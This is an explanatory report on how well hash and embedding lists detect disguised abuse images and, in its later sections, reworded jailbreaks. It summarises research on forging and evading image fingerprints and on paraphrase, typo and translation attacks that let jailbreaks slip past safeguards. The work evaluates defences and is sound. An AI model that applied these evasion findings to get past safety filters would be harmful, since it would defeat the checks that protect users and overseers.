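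Madden and colleagues set their threshold at 30 per cent because the fingerprints of most unrelated pictures differ by more than that, so an altered picture's fingerprint had to differ from the original's about as much as an unrelated picture's would. A real attacker only has to get past the threshold that the company uses, and the recommended one for PDQ is 31 bits, or 12 per cent. In the paper's appendix, the best attack under the same limits on attempts and damage changed at least 20 per cent of PDQ's bits for 10 per cent of images, and at least 10 per cent of the bits for 64 per cent of images. At the recommended threshold, between 10 and 64 per cent of images would therefore escape, even if the attacker had only 5,000 attempts.

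The PhotoDNA figures are harder to interpret because Madden and colleagues counted differing bits. PhotoDNA's fingerprint is a list of numbers, and a tiny change in a number can change many of its bits. If a number rises from 127 to 128, for example, all eight of its bits change. This may be why resizing changed more than 10 per cent of PhotoDNA's bits for 99 per cent of images in their tests, while Steinebach, who measured the distance between the numbers themselves, found that PhotoDNA is very robust to resizing. The 92 per cent success rate against PhotoDNA may be inflated for the same reason, though Deryck and colleagues have since shown that the function is easy to evade.

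The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Madden and colleagues showed that PDQ is fairly hard to evade for someone who has few attempts and must change the fingerprint a lot. The other teams showed that it is easy to evade for someone who can experiment freely, which anyone can do with PDQ.

### Could a rebuilt PDQ or PhotoDNA stop this?

Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of the bits of each fingerprint at random, so that an attacker can no longer tell which changes to the image help. With a tenth of the bits flipped, the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA fell from 92 to 27 per cent at their 30 per cent threshold, but at the 10 per cent threshold the attack still succeeded every time. The noise also interferes with ordinary matching. Flipping a tenth of PDQ's bits would change about 26 of them, which is most of the 31 differences its recommended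 threshold allows, before anyone had altered the picture. And the noise only hinders attackers who have to query the protected system, because anyone with a copy of the original function can compute fingerprints without it.

The same paper tests whether a picture can be rebuilt from its fingerprint, and whether noise makes this harder. Madden and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of pictures and fingerprints from three collections: handwritten digits, celebrity faces, and photographs of varied animals and vehicles. The network had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA, whose fingerprint is much longer than the other two, and the rebuilt faces were not good enough to identify anyone. The network failed on the varied photographs. The researchers concluded that it had mostly learned what a typical digit or face looks like. Deryck and colleagues' results for PhotoDNA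 are less reassuring, since they could recover the rough shapes in a picture from its fingerprint.

Other researchers have tried to build resistance into the fingerprint or the comparison. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a new image hash whose resistance to small changes they could prove. A company that switched to it would have to recompute its whole list from the original pictures, which GIFCT, for one, doesn't have.

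*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing hash but changes how pictures are compared. The system adds random noise to the two pictures being compared, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority result. It also makes an invisible change to each picture before it is published, which makes later copies harder to disguise. In tests on eight hashes that, like NeuralHash, use neural networks, the average success rate of attackers who knew everything about the system fell from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent. For attackers who did not know its inner workings, the rate fell from 20.6 to 1.3 per cent.

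The first figure in each pair, measured before any defence, also shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the function. The defence doesn't suit the databases in this report, because it requires treating a picture before it is shared. A photographer who wants to trace copies of her own work can do this, but it is too late for a picture that an abuser took and has already shared. The repeated comparisons also need the listed picture itself, and a member of a shared database has only its fingerprint.

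### People who don't try to hide

Defenders of hash matching can accept nearly all of this and still argue that it works, because PhotoDNA was built to recognise copies that had gone through ordinary handling online. Steinebach tested only robustness, which means surviving changes that happen in normal use. He distinguishes this from security, which means withstanding deliberate attacks on the hash function.

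PhotoDNA did very well at matching photographs that had been compressed or shrunk. When Steinebach heavily compressed 40,000 photographs, about 99 per cent of the copies had fingerprints within a distance of 175 from those of their originals. Shrinking the photographs gave nearly the same result. He considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise and saw no false matches in that range, but he expects that a company checking billions of images against a much larger list would need a stricter threshold.

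If most people who share known abuse images simply save and forward them, a fingerprint list will find most of what is shared. For example, if nine in ten shared copies are unaltered, a list that catches 99 per cent of those will find about 89 per cent of everything shared, even if it misses every disguised copy. Companies' match counts can show that many people don't disguise their files, but the true proportion is hard to establish because a well-disguised file doesn't produce a match.

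Some copies fail to match even when nobody has tried to disguise them. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports that NeuralHash often misses images that should share a fingerprint. Madden and colleagues applied four ordinary edits to 1,000 images. PDQ and NeuralHash worked well on compressed images and fairly well on resized ones, but one of the other edits moved the fingerprints of at least 96 per cent of images past the 30 per cent mark with all three functions. Anyone can make that edit on a phone, so some people will avoid a match without meaning to. Companies can fix particular gaps such as these, and Steinebach notes that Microsoft announced an update to PhotoDNA in 2023 that addresses two of them.

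The argument also depends on evasion remaining a specialist skill. Once someone puts an attack into a free app, its users need no skill. Jain and colleagues did not release their code, and Zhang and colleagues planned to withhold theirs until the companies had time to respond. Withholding code delays attackers, but capable AI coding tools make it easier for others to write such programs from the published descriptions.

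Part of the defenders' argument does apply to jailbreaks. Many people who use a jailbreak copy it from a forum or a public collection, perhaps without knowing why it works. A shared list that matched only exact or nearly exact text would still catch them at every member company once one member had found the prompt. This could considerably shorten the useful life of a popular jailbreak.

The argument is much weaker for jailbreak writers. Someone who forwards a forbidden picture may never think about fingerprints, but a jailbreak writer is trying to defeat a safeguard from the start. Jailbreak writers also find out quickly whether they succeeded, because the model either helps or refuses. An ordinary chatbot user therefore gets some of the feedback that an image attacker gets from a private copy of PDQ, though a refusal doesn't reveal how close the prompt came to matching or whether the list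 stopped it.

A jailbreak writer has far more room to make changes than someone sharing a known image, because the sharer wants that particular image while the writer will take any wording that gets the model's help. But the writer has to get the same text past both the fingerprint list and the model's own safeguards, and rewording a jailbreak may stop it from working on the model. An image only has to get past the fingerprint, and it still shows what it showed before if it is slightly damaged.

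Finally, lists of abuse images and lists of harmful prompts need different success rates. Finding 89 per cent of the copies of an abuse image is an achievement, because every copy removed spares the victim some harm. But when prompts seek help with a biological weapon, most of the danger probably comes from a few determined people, who are the least likely to paste in a well-known prompt.

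## Can a harmless image match a forbidden one?

A harmless image can match a forbidden one by chance or because someone has altered it to match. The cryptographers Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel call accidental matches "natural" collisions in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

A company can estimate how many natural collisions to expect, based on the hash, the threshold and the pictures, and hire enough reviewers to handle them. With forged collisions, an attacker decides how many there are and who receives them. Sending a few dozen to one person could be enough to frame that person, and a single picture that thousands of people pass on could occupy reviewers and delay their work on real abuse.

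A reviewer who opens a forged picture will normally see that it is harmless. This protects people well where the company can already see their files, but less well in encrypted messaging, as *Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, points out. An encrypted service promises that the company can't read anyone's messages. If software on the phone sends matching pictures to the company for review, a false match breaks that promise even if the reviewer clears it. Mistakes can also harm users after the review, because companies often ban users they have reported, even when the police later decide that the match was false.

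### NeuralHash in August 2021

In August 2021 Apple proposed to look for known abuse images among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Each device would compute a 96-bit fingerprint, called a NeuralHash, for every photo and compare it with an encrypted list stored on the device. Apple (2021) reported three false matches when it compared 100 million harmless photographs with fingerprints from NCMEC's collection, and none in a separate test on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. Apple would have acted only on accounts with about 30 or more matches, and only after a person had looked at the matches.

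NeuralHash was already part of Apple's operating system, and researchers extracted it that same month. Others published forged collisions almost at once. Apple replied that the researchers had analysed a generic version and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check the matches, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple's own security review of the plan had already described the second hash as a defence against forged matches.

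The second hash is a sensible defence because an attacker who can't compute it can't test whether a forged picture will pass. But it works only as long as it stays secret, which worried the computer-vision company Roboflow. Its *neuralhash collisions* (2021) said it was unclear how hard it would be to make one picture that fooled both hashes and the human reviewers. The blog Educated Guesswork expected human review to prevent most false reports to the police, but to work badly if reviewers had a huge number of pictures to check.

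The first forged collisions were single examples. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the attack works, using 10,000 ordinary photographs and 20,580 pictures of dogs that stood in for the forbidden images. A simulated attacker who knew the inner workings of NeuralHash gave 90.8 per cent of the photographs exactly the same fingerprint as one of the dog pictures. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the altered pictures scored 0.96 on average against their originals. Most had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. One altered picture showed a protest march, which a government might want to trace.

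For each photograph, the attacker aimed at the dog picture whose fingerprint was already closest. This is easier than aiming at one particular entry, but it is a fair test because someone who wants to frame a person doesn't care which forbidden picture the forgery matches. A real attacker would first need copies of listed pictures, because Apple had encrypted the list, and would probably have fewer targets to choose from.

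Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism and announced in December 2022 that it had cancelled it. Much of the criticism was about surveillance, so the collisions were probably only part of the reason. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it is now used for.

### Forged matches for PhotoDNA and PDQ

NeuralHash was never deployed for this purpose, but PhotoDNA and PDQ check huge numbers of pictures every day. Prokos and colleagues tried to forge matches for both. Their simulated attacker could compute fingerprints and knew the target fingerprint, but didn't need the original picture or any knowledge of how the fingerprinting function worked.

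The researchers tested 30 random pairs of photographs. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used loose thresholds, 90 bits for PDQ and 1,800 for PhotoDNA, based on the distances between different photographs. The PhotoDNA threshold applies to the sum of the differences between two images' lists of 144 numbers. Steinebach measured distance differently, so his thresholds of 150 to 175 are on another scale.

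| Function | Distance reached | Pairs | What the altered picture looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Below 1,800 | 25 to 27 of 30, depending on the version of the attack | Moderate noise |
| PhotoDNA | 342, the lowest reached | One published example | Only slightly worse than the original |
| PDQ | Below 90 bits | 30 of 30 | Nearly twice as much change as with PhotoDNA |
| PDQ | 0 bits, an exact match | All tested pairs, if the attack ran long enough | Heavy noise |

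PhotoDNA's success rate is a little uncertain because the paper's text gives 17 of 30 for what seems to be the main run.

A stricter threshold would help PDQ more than PhotoDNA. In one PDQ example, the two fingerprints started 120 bits apart, nearly as far as two random ones. The attacker needed to change only about 30 bits to get below 90, but would have to change nearly three times as many to reach the recommended threshold of 31. The picture was already badly degraded when the fingerprints were still 38 bits apart. A person might well delete such a picture instead of keeping or forwarding it, which would spoil an attempt to frame them. In one PhotoDNA example, the attacker reduced the distance from 6,162 to 342 and the picture still looked nearly the same.

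These attacks took three to four hours per picture. Later attacks on PhotoDNA were much faster, and Deryck and colleagues even produced exact collisions. In an exact collision, two different pictures have identical fingerprints, so no threshold can reject the match.

### How soon should a collision appear by chance?

An ideal 96-bit hash would behave like 96 fair coin tosses for each new picture. The chance that two particular pictures agree on every bit would be 1 in 2^96, a 29-digit number. But a collection of pictures contains far more pairs than pictures. A room of 23 people contains 253 pairs, which is why two of the people are more likely than not to share a birthday.

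A collection of N pictures has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly N²/2. For an ideal hash of n bits, the expected number of colliding pairs is therefore about

N² / 2^(n+1).

This reaches one half when N is 2^(n/2), which is about when the first collision should appear. Cryptographers call this value of N the birthday bound. For a 96-bit fingerprint, it is 2^48, or about 280 trillion pictures.

The first known natural collisions in NeuralHash came much sooner. In August 2021 Roboflow computed fingerprints for the 1.43 million photographs in ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train and test image software. Apart from thousands of exact copies, it found 595 collisions, nearly all between versions of the same picture with a different size, crop or watermark. Two were real mistakes, in which a nail matched a ski and a hatchet matched a nematode worm. Both pairs had plain backgrounds,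 so Roboflow thought such collisions might be rarer among the kinds of pictures on an abuse list.

Roboflow's count of more than 2 trillion pairs includes every pair twice, so the two mistakes occurred among about 1 trillion distinct pairs, a rate of 1 in 500 billion. That rate is far worse than an ideal hash would achieve, but still quite good for a system that finds resized and watermarked copies. Roboflow concluded that NeuralHash performed better than expected.

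### Faces collide much sooner

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suspected that NeuralHash would be less reliable on faces. They computed its fingerprints for 202,599 photographs of celebrities and for an equally large set of pictures without people. They also made four blurred versions of the face collection, because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide identities. They searched each set for identical fingerprints and checked by eye whether the matching pictures looked alike, counting doubtful cases as correct matches.

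Among ordinary faces, the first false match appeared after only about 2^16 (65,536) pictures, some four billion times fewer than the birthday bound. The full collection contained 12. The researchers describe these as the first natural collisions anyone had shown in NeuralHash, but Roboflow's nail and ski pair came almost five years earlier. Their new finding is that faces collide much more often. Twelve false matches among 20.5 billion pairs is a rate of about 1 in 1.7 billion, roughly 300 times the rate in ImageNet.

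| Pictures | Bits with a strong lean towards 0 or 1, out of 96 | Pictures needed for a collision if bits were uneven but independent | Pictures before the first false match | False matches in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 245 trillion | None found | 0 |
| Faces | 30 | 12 trillion | 70,000 | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 39 | 2.4 trillion | 38,000 | 12 |
| Faces, blur on the face only | 49 | 510 billion | 70,000 | 6 |
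| Faces, medium blur | 51 | 190 billion | 6,200 | 126 |
| Faces, strong blur | 61 | 18 billion | 3,100 | 270 |

Two things go wrong with faces. The first is that many bits lean one way. If bit i is a 1 for a share pᵢ of all pictures, two pictures agree on it with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². A fair bit agrees half the time, but one that is a 1 for 80 per cent of pictures agrees 68 per cent of the time. If the bits are independent, the chance that all 96 agree is the product of these probabilities:

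P = ∏ (pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²).

For ordinary faces, this lowers the number of pictures needed from 280 trillion to 12 trillion, still far more than 65,536. The rest of the gap must come mostly from bits that vary together. If two bits nearly always have the same value, the second adds almost nothing to the fingerprint. In pictures without people, only 0.2 per cent of bit pairs were clearly related in this way, compared with 14 per cent in faces and 48 per cent in strongly blurred faces. Portraits tend to have the same layout, with a bright oval in the middle and hair around it, so many bits probably record what all portraits have in common.

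The researchers express the damage as an effective length, the number of bits an ideal hash would need to collide equally often. NeuralHash produces 96-bit hashes, but its effective length on ordinary faces is about 31 bits. A new version that Apple put on its Macs around the end of 2023 produced the same 12 false matches on ordinary faces, and more than 1,000 on strongly blurred ones.

PhotoDNA's fingerprint is 12 times as long as NeuralHash's, but it also has to accept near matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it with Steinebach's recommended distance measure and thresholds. At a threshold of 150, one pair of different faces matched, at a distance of 144. At 175, 32 such pairs matched, and the first appeared after about 25,000 pictures. The fingerprint's effective length was 34 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 bits at 175. On faces, PhotoDNA made false matches more often than NeuralHash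 at the looser threshold of 175.

Steinebach had found no false matches at either threshold, but his large test sets contained varied photographs, and his set of similar-looking people, cheerleaders in similar poses, was small. The 2,000 pictures he used from it make about 2 million pairs. At the rate found for celebrity faces, he would have needed hundreds of millions of pairs to expect one false match at the threshold of 175.

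### How many true copies did the hashes miss?

The face collection also contained at least 4,629 pictures that the researchers judged to be duplicates or near-duplicates of others. NeuralHash missed 65 per cent of them. PhotoDNA missed 24 per cent at a threshold of 150 and 18 per cent at 175, although Steinebach had found that about 99 per cent of compressed copies matched at thresholds in this range.

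The NeuralHash figure counts only identical fingerprints. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel understood Apple's documents to allow near matches too, which would have caught more copies but also caused more false matches. But Educated Guesswork described the system as needing exact matches, and warned that different devices could compute slightly different fingerprints for the same picture. If that is right, Apple's system would have missed some unaltered copies.

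The figures probably understate how well PhotoDNA works. The researchers' examples of near-duplicates include identical pictures, pictures with a different filter, and two photographs of a person in a very similar pose. A perceptual hash is meant to find copies of one photograph, so failing to match two separate shots isn't clearly an error. The paper doesn't break down the missed pictures by type. Steinebach's compressed copies are a better guide to how PhotoDNA treats a file that people save and forward, while the face collection is a better guide to how it treats one that someone has edited.

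### What the companies answered, and what the faces leave out

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results. It acknowledged the problems and said it was looking into solutions. Microsoft also held discussions with the researchers, who had worked with leaked PhotoDNA code that might have been out of date. The researchers confirm that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

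Neither company has shown how often these errors occur with real abuse images. The researchers asked organisations that hold such material for help, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper. They acknowledge that their celebrity photographs are a narrow collection. Most are frontal portraits, and more than 70 per cent show white people. Real abuse images vary more, so their error rates may be somewhat lower. The single false match at 150 is also too little evidence for a reliable rate.

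The hashes produced no false matches among pictures without people, which suggests that they work well on most of what people upload. But a company that tested them only on a varied sample could easily conclude that false matches hardly ever happen, and then encounter them among photographs of people, where a false accusation does the most harm.

### One in 50 billion of what?

For years the usual answer to worries about false matches has been that PhotoDNA makes one error in 50 billion. The figure goes back at least to 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, required that the technology wrongly classify an image no more than once in 50 billion times. Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, told the US Congress that the expected error rate was about 1 in 50 billion, without explaining how anyone had measured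 it. By 2023 the European Commission was telling the European Parliament that the estimate came from testing. Steinebach mentions an even lower figure from an NCMEC study, less than 1 in a trillion, and suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

It is also unclear whether the published rate is the chance that a harmless image matches any entry on the list or the chance that it matches one particular entry. If U people each upload one harmless picture and the list has D entries, there are U × D comparisons. If the rate is a chance p per comparison, the expected number of false matches is U × D × p. If it is a chance q per image, it already includes the whole list, and the expected number is U × q.

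Farid's testimony puts uploads to Facebook at about one billion a day. Treating all of them as harmless pictures, the two readings of "1 in 50 billion" give very different results:

| Fingerprints on the list | False matches a day if the rate is per image | False matches a day if the rate is per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 0.02 | 200,000 |

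Facebook would see about seven false matches a year on the first reading and, with a million entries, 20,000 a day on the second. Farid says that PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95 per cent of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received in 2018, or about 47,000 a day from all companies. So 20,000 false matches a day at one company would be a serious burden on its reviewers.

The wording of the 2008 requirement fits the first reading better. But a per-image rate is meaningful only if the size of the list is known, and nobody has published the size of this list.

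The missing unit also affects how much the new study weakens the claim. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report false positive rates between 1 in 1,000 and more than 1 in 10, depending on the pictures and the size of the collection, and contrast them with 1 in 50 billion. Their higher rates are projections for very large collections in which every picture is compared with every other. For example, they estimate that at a threshold of 175, 16 per cent of 100 million faces would falsely match at least one other face. This is roughly the risk for one harmless portrait checked against a list of 100 million portraits. For a list of one million, their estimate falls to 0.16 per cent, or to 0.005 per cent if the threshold is also lowered to 150.

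If the claimed rate of 1 in 50 billion is per pair of images, the result at the stricter threshold of 150 barely conflicts with it. PhotoDNA made one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons at that threshold, and a test of that size would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one even if the claim were true. At 175, it made 32 false matches, or 1 in 640 million, which is about 80 times the claimed rate. If the claim is per image, as the requirement suggests, the false match rate for faces is far above it at both thresholds. With a list of one million portraits, about one harmless portrait in 20,000 would produce a false match at 150, and about one in 640 at 175.

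The researchers cite Meta's reported false positive rate of 0.12 per cent after appeals in 2024 as support for their estimates, but this is probably a different quantity. Because the rate depends on appeals, it most likely describes the share of Meta's decisions that were wrong. If it instead meant that 0.12 per cent of harmless uploads produced false matches, a billion such uploads a day would leave Meta with 1.2 million false matches to deal with.

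Apple was clearer about its units. Its three false matches in 100 million are a rate per image, measured against a real list whose length Roboflow couldn't find out. At the rate Roboflow found in ImageNet, a list of only about 15,000 entries would have produced the same number. Apple's better-known promise, less than one chance in a trillion, was per account and relied on requiring many matches. To set that number of matches, Apple assumed an error rate of 1 in a million per image, more than 30 times the rate it had measured.

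Apple's test on the most relevant pictures was its smallest, so the margin may be narrower than it looks. Adult pornography probably resembles the listed material more than holiday photographs do. Apple found no false matches in 500,000 pornographic pictures, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170,000, six times the rate Apple cautiously assumed. Anyone who builds a list of jailbreaks will face the same problem. Testing the list on a billion everyday prompts about recipes and homework would reveal little about how often it would wrongly flag a security researcher, whose harmless questions look much more like the entries on it.

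## Does rewording a known jailbreak escape a match?

Any rewording of a known jailbreak defeats an exact hash, and enough rewording defeats a comparison of wording. Matching by meaning, using embeddings, is harder to escape. A list that does this can still find most prompts of a familiar type after translation into another language, but it misses most prompts that are unlike anything on it. Researchers have mostly tested such lists with attacks made for other purposes, so it is unclear how well the lists would catch jailbreaks reworded specifically to get past them.

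### A jailbreak only has to work

A reworded jailbreak can escape a match because it only has to make the model comply, and two prompts can do that without sharing a word. An altered picture still has to look like the original, so image fingerprints can compare appearance. A prompt fingerprint would ideally measure whether two prompts have the same effect on the model, but none of the usual text fingerprints does. Embeddings come closest because they compare meaning, but a jailbreak writer can change the meaning too, as long as the model still helps.

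Computer code offers a harmless example. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a language model's training data for texts that gave away the answers to programming tests. They counted a text as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the problem in the text was enough to solve the one in the test. In one such pair, two short programs both flatten a nested list. They have hardly a line in common, because one keeps a stack of unfinished items and the other calls itself for each inner list.

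### Exact hashes and word overlap

Popular jailbreaks circulate in many versions. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared online in the year to December 2023 and sorted them into 131 families by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The larger families appeared in seven places online on average and kept circulating for 208 days. That is long enough for a shared list to be useful, but a list of exact hashes would need a separate entry for every version.

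Word overlap could link many of these versions, and it is especially suited to the many jailbreaks that reuse a long text and change only the forbidden question. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which compares texts by runs of five words, points out that many web pages are similarly identical except for a few fields filled in differently. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), so changing the question hardly affects the overlap.

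Heavier rewording does affect matching, and so does extra text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a short text inside a much longer one can score low, so a listed jailbreak pasted into a long document could escape a match. An operator can address this by measuring how much of the listed prompt appears in the document, but that doesn't help with a paraphrase.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such checks miss by running pairs of texts with the same function through the filters that AI developers use to remove test questions from training data. A word-overlap check with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a search for long runs of shared text, removed 0.09 per cent of the pairs from one programming test and none from another. The best single filter removed 6.5 per cent. Many of these texts were probably written independently of each other, so a reworded copy of a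 listed jailbreak would usually be easier to find than these pairs were.

Deliberate rewriting can be just as effective, though. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rephrase exam questions until a word-overlap check no longer found them. The rephrased questions kept what was useful. When the researchers trained an older model, Llama 2, on them, its score on the original exam rose from 54.8 to 85.9. This is a close harmless parallel to evading a prompt list, since a machine did the rewriting and could test its work against the check.

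Detectors that look for telltale words and patterns have similar trouble. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested one on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained a reworded prompt injection (an instruction planted in a text for an AI model to obey). The detector found 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless documents. It found every injection in three of the five attack categories but only one of six in the worst. One component, which had scored perfectly in an earlier test, found nothing in this one because the new instructions matched the businesslike tone of the surrounding text.

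### GPT-3.5's safeguard in 2023

The best-known test of rewording on actual jailbreaks is now three years old. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, became much harder to jailbreak after an update in November 2023. The average success rate of jailbreaks from the major families fell from 0.671 to 0.103, and that of the best one from 0.997 to 0.477. The updated model also refused to do simple sums if someone attached one of the blocked jailbreaks to the question. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

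They then put typing errors into the prompts at random. The last column of this table estimates the remaining word overlap. If someone alters a share p of the words at random, a run of k words survives with probability q = (1 − p)^k, and the overlap with the original is about q / (2 − q). The estimates use k = 4.

| Words altered | Success rate of the best jailbreak | Average success rate | Expected word overlap with the original |
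|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.477 | 0.103 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.517 | 0.269 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.778 | 0.388 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.857 | 0.279 | 0.49 |

Full paraphrases had similar effects. They raised the best jailbreak's success rate to between 0.600 and 0.714 and the average to between 0.344 and 0.376. On average, the researchers needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on a prompt's original success rate.

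The averages better show what an ordinary user could expect, because the other figures are for the most successful prompt only. On average, altering 10 per cent of the words worked less well than altering 5 per cent. The extra errors probably damaged some jailbreaks so much that the model no longer followed them, which limits how much jailbreak writers can reword.

These results don't show how well a shared database would have worked. OpenAI never described the safeguard, which could have been a list, a classifier or more safety training. A word-overlap list with a threshold of 0.9 would probably have matched most prompts with 1 per cent of their words altered, but missed most with 5 per cent altered. A spelling corrector could restore many of those matches, but it wouldn't help against the paraphrases.

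### Matching by meaning

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) compared a database of embeddings with classifiers trained on the same kind of data. The researchers used 1,580 known jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, set aside a fifth for testing and put the rest into the database. Unlike a shared list of forbidden items, the database therefore contained harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks. Each test prompt received the label of the entry with the most similar embedding.

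The database missed 12.0 per cent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the harmless prompts. The best classifier missed 21.9 per cent but wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent. The classifier had a slightly higher F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, at 0.83 against 0.79. The difference in false alarms would matter more in practice. If a service received a million prompts, a thousand of them jailbreaks, the database would catch about 880 of the jailbreaks and flag about 31,000 harmless prompts, while the classifier would catch about 780 and flag about 9,200.

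The test prompts were a random sample from the same collections as the database's entries, and nobody had reworded them to defeat the database. The largest collection was the one Shen and colleagues had sorted into families. Galinkin and Sablotny removed duplicates, but many test prompts probably still had a close variant in the database. The 12 per cent is therefore best read as the miss rate for jailbreaks that people copy and modify casually.

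*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) reports a tougher test. The system used a multilingual embedding model and blocked any new prompt whose embedding was close enough to that of one of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. The researchers machine-translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which changes every word but mostly keeps the meaning. They set the threshold to flag at most 1 per cent of harmless prompts.

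| Test prompts | Share caught in English | Share caught after translation |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the list | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Another collection of prompt injections | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis, a broad set of unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered the catch rate surprisingly little. Results differ far more between rows than between columns, so an unfamiliar kind of prompt is more likely to be missed than a familiar kind in unfamiliar wording. Many of the prompts in the last two sets are plain harmful requests that were never on the list in any form, so some of these misses aren't failures to recognise a listed item. But a jailbreak that takes a new approach isn't on the list either. A good embedding makes it harder to escape a match by rephrasing, but it doesn't stop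 a writer who changes the idea.

The first row is odd because the list caught only a quarter of the unsafe prompts in a collection that Alanova and colleagues describe as one of the easier ones. They also report that the filter prevented 96 per cent of successful jailbreaks from the same collection, which makes sense only if they used a much looser threshold for that test.

A looser threshold would cause many false alarms. In another test on that collection, the full list caught 98 per cent of the unsafe English prompts but flagged 80 per cent of the harmless ones. With only a quarter of the entries, it caught 95 per cent of the unsafe prompts and flagged 63 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding reworded versions to a list, as members of image databases have done with altered footage, would therefore make it flag more harmless prompts unless the operator tightened the threshold.

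Matching prompts by meaning would probably wrongly flag people who write fiction or play games with a chatbot more often than other users. When Shen and colleagues mapped the embeddings of their prompts, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for stories and role-play, because many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character.

### Are paraphrases or typing errors worse for an embedding?

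Fact-checkers use embeddings in much the same way, to compare a new claim with a database of claims already checked. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) edited claims as social media users do and measured how well 12 retrieval methods still found the right fact-check. On one collection of about 14,000 fact-checks, having a language model rewrite the claims changed the methods' accuracy scores by only −1.7 to +5.3 points, so some methods did better on the rewritten claims.

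Typing errors and dialect lowered scores more. Typing errors lowered the score of one older embedding model by up to 15.8 points, while two newer models built from large language models lost less than one point. Companies with enough computing power could therefore make their lists less sensitive to typing errors by using a newer model.

The result for rewriting is less reassuring than it looks, because the rewritten claims must have kept most of the important words, such as names and places. One of the 12 methods compared only words, without an embedding, and rewriting hardly affected it either. A reworded claim about a politician still has to name the politician, but a jailbreak has no comparable words that its writer has to keep. The edits were also meant to be natural, not to defeat the search.

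A system can also use the embedding search only to find candidates, then have a language model check whether each one is really a match. Yang and colleagues proposed this for exam questions. Spiesberger and colleagues needed it for code, because between 15 and 40 per cent of their pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were not duplicates. The second step removes false alarms, but it can't recover a prompt that the first step missed. Magomere and colleagues found that even a strong second step could not fully make up for such misses.

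### Detectors that remember past attacks

A newer kind of detector stores the hidden states that a prompt produces in a language model. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads, and they partly reflect how it interprets the text. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, built a detector that keeps the hidden states of past attacks and harmless prompts. It retrieves the stored examples most similar to a new prompt and checks whether the prompt is closer to the attacks or to the harmless ones. In a second stage, one language model drafts an answer and another judges whether that answer is safe. The detector then adds what it has learned to its memory.

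The researchers generated 850 prompts with each of six published attack methods. They also tried the memory without the second stage, apparently on Llama 2:

| Type of attack | Caught by memory alone | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised text (GCG) | 76% | 99% |
| Automatically evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 95% | 98% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 72% | 76% |
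| Requests broken into parts (DrAttack) | 55% | 65% |
| Encoded requests | 0% | 60% |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 3% | 19% |

Memory alone did well on attacks that resemble one another but failed almost completely when the text looked entirely different. The result for Zulu was much worse than the results for Russian, Chinese and Arabic in the study by Alanova and colleagues. A small model like Llama 2 was probably trained on little Zulu, so its hidden states may contain little information about what a Zulu prompt means. With Mistral 7B as the underlying model, the full system caught 92 per cent of the Zulu prompts.

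These attacks were designed to beat the models' own safeguards, not the memory. Leng and colleagues repeated attacks for up to ten rounds and found that detection improved as the memory filled up, but the attackers didn't adjust their prompts to avoid what the memory contained. The scores in the table also appear to cover only attacks, so they don't measure how many harmless prompts the system would flag. And companies with different models couldn't pool such memories directly, just as they couldn't pool embeddings from different models.

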